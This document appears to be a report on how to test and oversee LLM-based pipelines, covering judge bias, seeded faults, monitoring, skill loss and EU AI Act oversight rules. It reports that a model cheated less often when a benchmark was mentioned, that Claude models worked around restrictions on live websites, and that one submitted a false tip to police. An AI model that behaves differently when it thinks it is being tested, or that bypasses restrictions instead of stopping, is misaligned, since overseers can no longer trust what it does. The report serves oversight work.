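In November 2026, Epoch AI repeated its test on six models. None met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. General benchmarks would therefore have been a poor guide to this work. The models tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

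That last result is a serious problem for anyone using an LLM judge to test human feedback, because the judge may mark a reply down for the changes a person made to improve it. However, the result depends on Epoch being right about which work was better.

A strong model may prefer its own output because that output is better, not because the model is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly used open-ended tasks, where it is hard to tell which is the case. On tasks with one right answer, a builder can test for bias by giving the judge pairs in which its own answer is wrong and another model's is right, and counting how often it chooses its own.

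Judges also respond to length and style. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave models that judge answers about images two answers with the same meaning, one longer than the other. The extra length swayed them more than swapping the order of the answers did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias, such as a preference for headings and bullet points, and found that it ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 between conditions. Length bias differed between model families in the same study, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

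When a builder compares arrangements, these biases favour some over others. Self-correction may well make a reply longer and more polished, while a reviewer's correction may be one plain sentence. A biased judge would then prefer self-correction even if the reviewer's version was more accurate. The judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment often failed to choose the version that feedback had corrected, and Agent Laboratory's automated reviewers greatly overrated papers written without human help.

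Using a judge from a different developer removes the most obvious source of self-preference. The tester can also remove formatting, show each pair in both orders, and treat a choice that changes with the order as a tie. Narrow questions help too, because the answer to "Does the refund match the amount paid?" depends less on taste than the answer to "Which reply is better?"

### Planting faults and reading the results

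A normal batch of work may contain too few errors to measure what share the reviewer catches. The tester can add more by taking replies known to be right, changing one detail in each, and mixing them into the reviewer's queue, while making sure that none reaches a customer. The tester should also record how many good replies the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 100 seeded faults, close to the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. For k catches among n faults, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range:

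(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

Here the range is roughly 9% to 22%. If the reviewer had caught 3 of 20, it would be 5% to 36%, too wide for most decisions. The formula also assumes the faults are independent. Giving ten faults to each of ten reviewers reveals less about reviewers in general than giving one fault to each of 100 reviewers, because one very careful or careless reviewer can affect ten results.

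An automatic check that catches every seeded fault may still have a miss rate above zero. If it missed 1% of faults, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n trials without a miss is about 3/n, so after 30 trials the miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The faults also need to be varied, because a check that catches 300 wrong amounts may miss every payment to the wrong card.

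Seeded faults can also help estimate how many real errors got through. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 seeded faults and 30 real errors in the same queue, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 20. This works only if the seeded faults and the real errors are equally hard to catch.

Planted faults often differ from natural ones in how hard they are to catch. A planted fault may be easier to catch because it has nothing to do with the rest of the work, as was probably true of many of Anthropic's planted commands. It may be harder because the tester chose a plausible wrong name, whereas a model that misunderstood a request might leave other signs of confusion. The models Tsui tested caught very few natural errors, even when those errors seemed to be the user's, so a model that does well on planted faults may do much worse on natural ones.

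Errors that the pipeline has made are more realistic than errors invented for the test. But a team learns about most of them from complaints, so its collection will contain too few of the errors that nobody notices. It is best to use both kinds and report their catch rates separately.

### How a good result can mislead

A test with too many easy cases makes the arrangement look more reliable than it is. Too many difficult cases can push first-draft accuracy below the corrector's break-even point, which makes the corrector look useful when it isn't. The test should have the same mix of cases as the real work, or the builder should weight the results to match that mix.

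Reviewers who know that someone is watching may read more carefully than usual. The shop can reduce this effect by telling staff that seeded faults will appear from time to time, without saying when.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one task, but testers would be wise to make test prompts identical to real ones.

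The difference between the two versions also shows how quickly a test can go out of date. A builder should record the exact versions of the models, prompts and judge, keep the test cases, and rerun them whenever a model, prompt or judge changes.

A blind spot that the reviewer shares with the model is the hardest problem to notice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a builder would have to know in advance which one that was.

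Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of tests, two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. The overlap depends on the task, though, since Claude and GPT-5.4 found many different errors in Song's experiment.

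Suppose 10% of the shop's replies are wrong, and an LLM judge also makes mistakes on 10% of replies. If the mistakes were independent, the judge would wrongly accept 1% of all replies. If it misreads the same dates as the first model and so accepts 60% of the wrong replies, it wrongly accepts 6% of all replies. Its remaining mistakes are right replies that it rejects, which make up 4% of the total. Together with the 4% that it correctly rejects, this gives a reported error rate of 8%, which looks close to the true 10% although the judge has missed most of the errors. The tester can measure how often the judge shares the first model's mistakes by giving it real errors whose right answers came from the order database or a phone call to the customer.

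A human reviewer can also lack the same information as the model. If the manager never told anyone about the longer Christmas return window, the model, the reviewer and the grader may all wrongly agree to refuse a return. Some of the correct answers in the test should therefore come from people or records that neither the model nor the reviewer consulted.

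## Overseeing a tool once it is deployed

A pre-launch test uses a fixed set of cases and newly trained reviewers. After launch, customers send new kinds of requests, suppliers update the models, and reviewers get used to pressing "approve". People then supervise differently, often without anyone deciding that they should.

### From approving to monitoring

The clearest record of this change comes from programmers who use coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.)

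A new user can refuse a proposed action at the approval prompt, but a user who has turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. The rise in interruptions therefore supports the earlier idea that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work. If they had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer.

That doesn't prove experienced users monitor well. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If experienced users follow the same pattern, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many mistakes they miss. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. Because the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026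 must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Monitoring gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. A programmer who comes back later can at least run the code's tests, which Anthropic says makes software unusually easy to supervise. A wrong refund is harder to catch because it goes through without an error.

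The agent can also stop and ask the user for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. But these stops happen only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so they do not protect against errors it makes confidently.

### Workflows that nobody approves

Many pipelines never had an approval step. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting steps on a screen. They traced whether a model's output could reach an external action, such as sending a message. Their study includes the Gmail workflow described at the start.

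| Route from the model to an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through rules, parsing or other program logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Directly | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Through a person | 167 | 2.8% |
| No route found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Unclear | 372 | 6.2% |

Only 3.9% of the 4,268 workflows whose output could reach an external action included a step for a person to approve it first. This figure can overstate human oversight, because a workflow counted even if a person controlled just one of its routes. However, the researchers looked for explicit approval steps, so they may have missed designs that leave a draft for someone to send. The workflows are also public templates, and a business might add a review step before using one.

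Anthropic gives a much higher figure, estimating that 73% of the actions agents take through its API have some human involvement. But nearly half of those actions are in software engineering, where a person is often directing the agent, whereas an n8n workflow can start by itself when an email arrives. Claude also classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper limit.

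One of the n8n templates handles an easily forgotten case, in which the reviewer doesn't respond. After a model improves a text, the workflow sends it to a person by email or Slack for approval. If the person approves, the workflow publishes the text, and if nobody answers in time, it passes the request to a manager. Without that last step, customers could wait a week while a reviewer is on holiday.

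### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Adding a human overseer may not solve the problem for long. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because of how agents are designed. The user has to fill several roles at once and follow plans and explanations that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Users cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

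The other part of the argument concerns long use and goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the task and the less they know about what the system is doing. Yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they most need that practice and knowledge. If the shop's pipeline handles ordinary refunds for a year and then fails during a product recall, the staff must settle the year's hardest cases by hand without having practised on ordinary ones.

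Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. If a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident, that version will learn to sound confident, and its reports will become easier to skim and harder to question.

### The evidence for skill loss

There is good evidence, including the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers, that reviewers' attention fades within a session, though a break may cure this tiredness. The evidence is weaker for skill loss, where even a rested reviewer does worse than they did a year earlier.

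Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without running an experiment. They rely on research into earlier kinds of automation, studies of critical thinking among AI users, and programmers' accounts of how dull reviewing has become. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with an LLM. This reduction is unsurprising while a program does part of the writing, and it doesn't by itself show that the writers have lost an ability. A more direct study would test how well reviewers find errors planted on purpose, before a pipeline is introduced and six months later, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

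Better evidence that skill is worth keeping comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts, users whom a model rated as experts in the task still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

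The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. The study measures knowledge of the subject rather than skill at coding, so an accountant who knows the reconciliation rules can count as an expert. For the shop, this suggests that whoever takes over from the pipeline should know the returns policy well, even if they know little about language models. New staff may never learn the policy if the pipeline handles every easy case.

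Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as one step in a long plan. The interruption figures partly support the objection, since experienced users seem to change their methods. But the figures can't show whether those users are as good at spotting a bad action as they were before.

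### Keeping reviewers in practice

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are mostly untested on AI agents, but several are easy to adopt. For example, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's, because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen. They can also regularly do the underlying task without AI.

The shop could combine these two. Each day, supervisors would work out 40 randomly chosen refunds from the customer's message and the order record, and only then look at the pipeline's answers. At five minutes per refund, this would take a little over three hours. It would keep the staff in practice, and the disagreements would show how often the pipeline is wrong, because its answers couldn't have influenced the supervisors.

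Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and an end to targets that reward people for approving quickly. They would track how long reviews take, because a reviewer who gets faster while approving the same share may have stopped reading, or may just have become better at the job. Seeded faults can help tell which, since a reviewer who has stopped reading will start to miss them.

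These measures have drawbacks. Records of each reviewer's speed are a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use them in a pay review. Early evidence suggests that people dislike designs that reduce their overreliance on AI, so a shop may get complaints even when the design works. Users would prefer better explanations from the agent, but they rarely read explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can make a wrong action more convincing.

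### Loosening review in stages

A builder can plan the reduction in human review instead of letting it happen. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, physicians review its work in three stages:

| Stage | What a physician does | What the review can achieve |
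|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | Stop a mistake before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | Correct a patient's treatment and find patterns |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Show whether the error rate has changed |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm at every stage.

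The early stages can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If the physician finds no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be almost 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physician notices every error, and they double if the physician notices only half.

Sampling finds a new problem sooner when the sample is larger. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong. A physician who checks 20 a week has an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one each week, and would take five or six weeks on average to see the first. Checking 100 a week raises the weekly chance to 63%.

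A builder who copies this design should set a required result for each stage as well as a number of cases. The shop might require 300 consecutive refunds with none paid to the wrong person before it stops approving refunds in advance. It should also decide what would move the pipeline back a stage.

The pilot leaves the company answerable for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months but states that this is not an endorsement. Patients who are physically harmed can still take legal action under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

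### A false tip found two months later

Review after the fact is useful only if somebody finds the problem in time. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

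A weekly sample like Utah's would probably have missed the tip too, because a small sample of a very large number of actions is unlikely to include a single strange one. Sampling is good at finding frequent errors, but for rare ones it works better to alert a supervisor whenever an agent takes a particular kind of action, such as submitting a form on an unfamiliar website. Blocking the action is safer still, and Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

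The longer a repeated error goes unnoticed, the more damage it does. If the shop's pipeline handles 2,000 refunds a day and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong card, it makes two wrong payments a day. A supervisor who notices on the first evening has two payments to recover, but after two months there are about 120.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit. A refund pipeline would probably fall outside these rules.

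The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

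Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting where people use the system, and that awareness is hard to enforce. An on-screen warning might raise awareness, but it wouldn't give a recruiter with 300 applications more time to read them.

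The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough to prove human oversight. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people on it have the training or time to oversee the system.

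These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the model in a pipeline might count as a significant change, so a builder should take legal advice before relying on the exemption.

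One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Builders therefore still have little official detail on what adequate oversight looks like.

### Whether an approval button would satisfy Article 14

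Suppose a company uses AI to sort job applications, and a recruiter sees the message "Reject this candidate?" with one button to approve and another to refuse. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Ability | Does the button provide it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | No. The recruiter needs to know its error rates and which applications it handles badly |
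| Remain aware of automation bias | No. This takes training, and probably some feedback on past decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Only if the application and the reasons for rejection appear beside it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Partly. Refusing saves this candidate but doesn't reverse yesterday's rejections |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop | No. The next candidate's rejection appears a second later |

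The button alone would probably not be enough, because Anthropic's testers could refuse dangerous commands and still approved most of them.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. A system that runs by itself might comply if trained people monitored it, understood what they saw, and could reverse its decisions and stop it. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the view is close to the law's wording.

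### What to settle before launch

Whether or not the law applies, the shop should decide six things before its pipeline handles real refunds.

- **Limits.** Ordinary code should enforce these, so that the model can't talk its way past them. The pipeline might pay only the card that made the purchase, never more than the order's price, and no more than a fixed total each day.
- **Undo.** Holding each payment for a day gives a supervisor time to cancel it. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, but one of its examples is sending an email to a customer, which the refund pipeline does constantly. Emails that promise large sums should wait for approval.
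- **Logs.** The shop needs the original record of what the model received and did, because an agent's own summary may leave out a failure. Six months is a sensible minimum even where no law requires it. A log that the shop deleted after 30 days would have been useless for investigating an action that came to light after two months.
- **Sampling.** A person should check 100 randomly chosen automatic refunds a day, including some that the pipeline was very confident about. Alerts should cover rare events that a sample would miss, such as a refund to a customer who never ordered anything.
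- **Triggers for returning to human review.** If reviewers normally find two errors in 100 refunds, the shop could bring back approval on any day when they find six. Chance alone would cause this about one day in 65. If the error rate rose to 8%, the trigger would work on the first day about 82% of the time. The shop should return only the affected type of refund to human approval, as T-Tech did with its support cases, because nobody has time to approve all 2,000.
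- **A named person.** One supervisor should be able to stop the pipeline without asking permission, with a deputy for holidays. They need hours set aside for the logs and samples, and their pay shouldn't depend on how many refunds go through without review.
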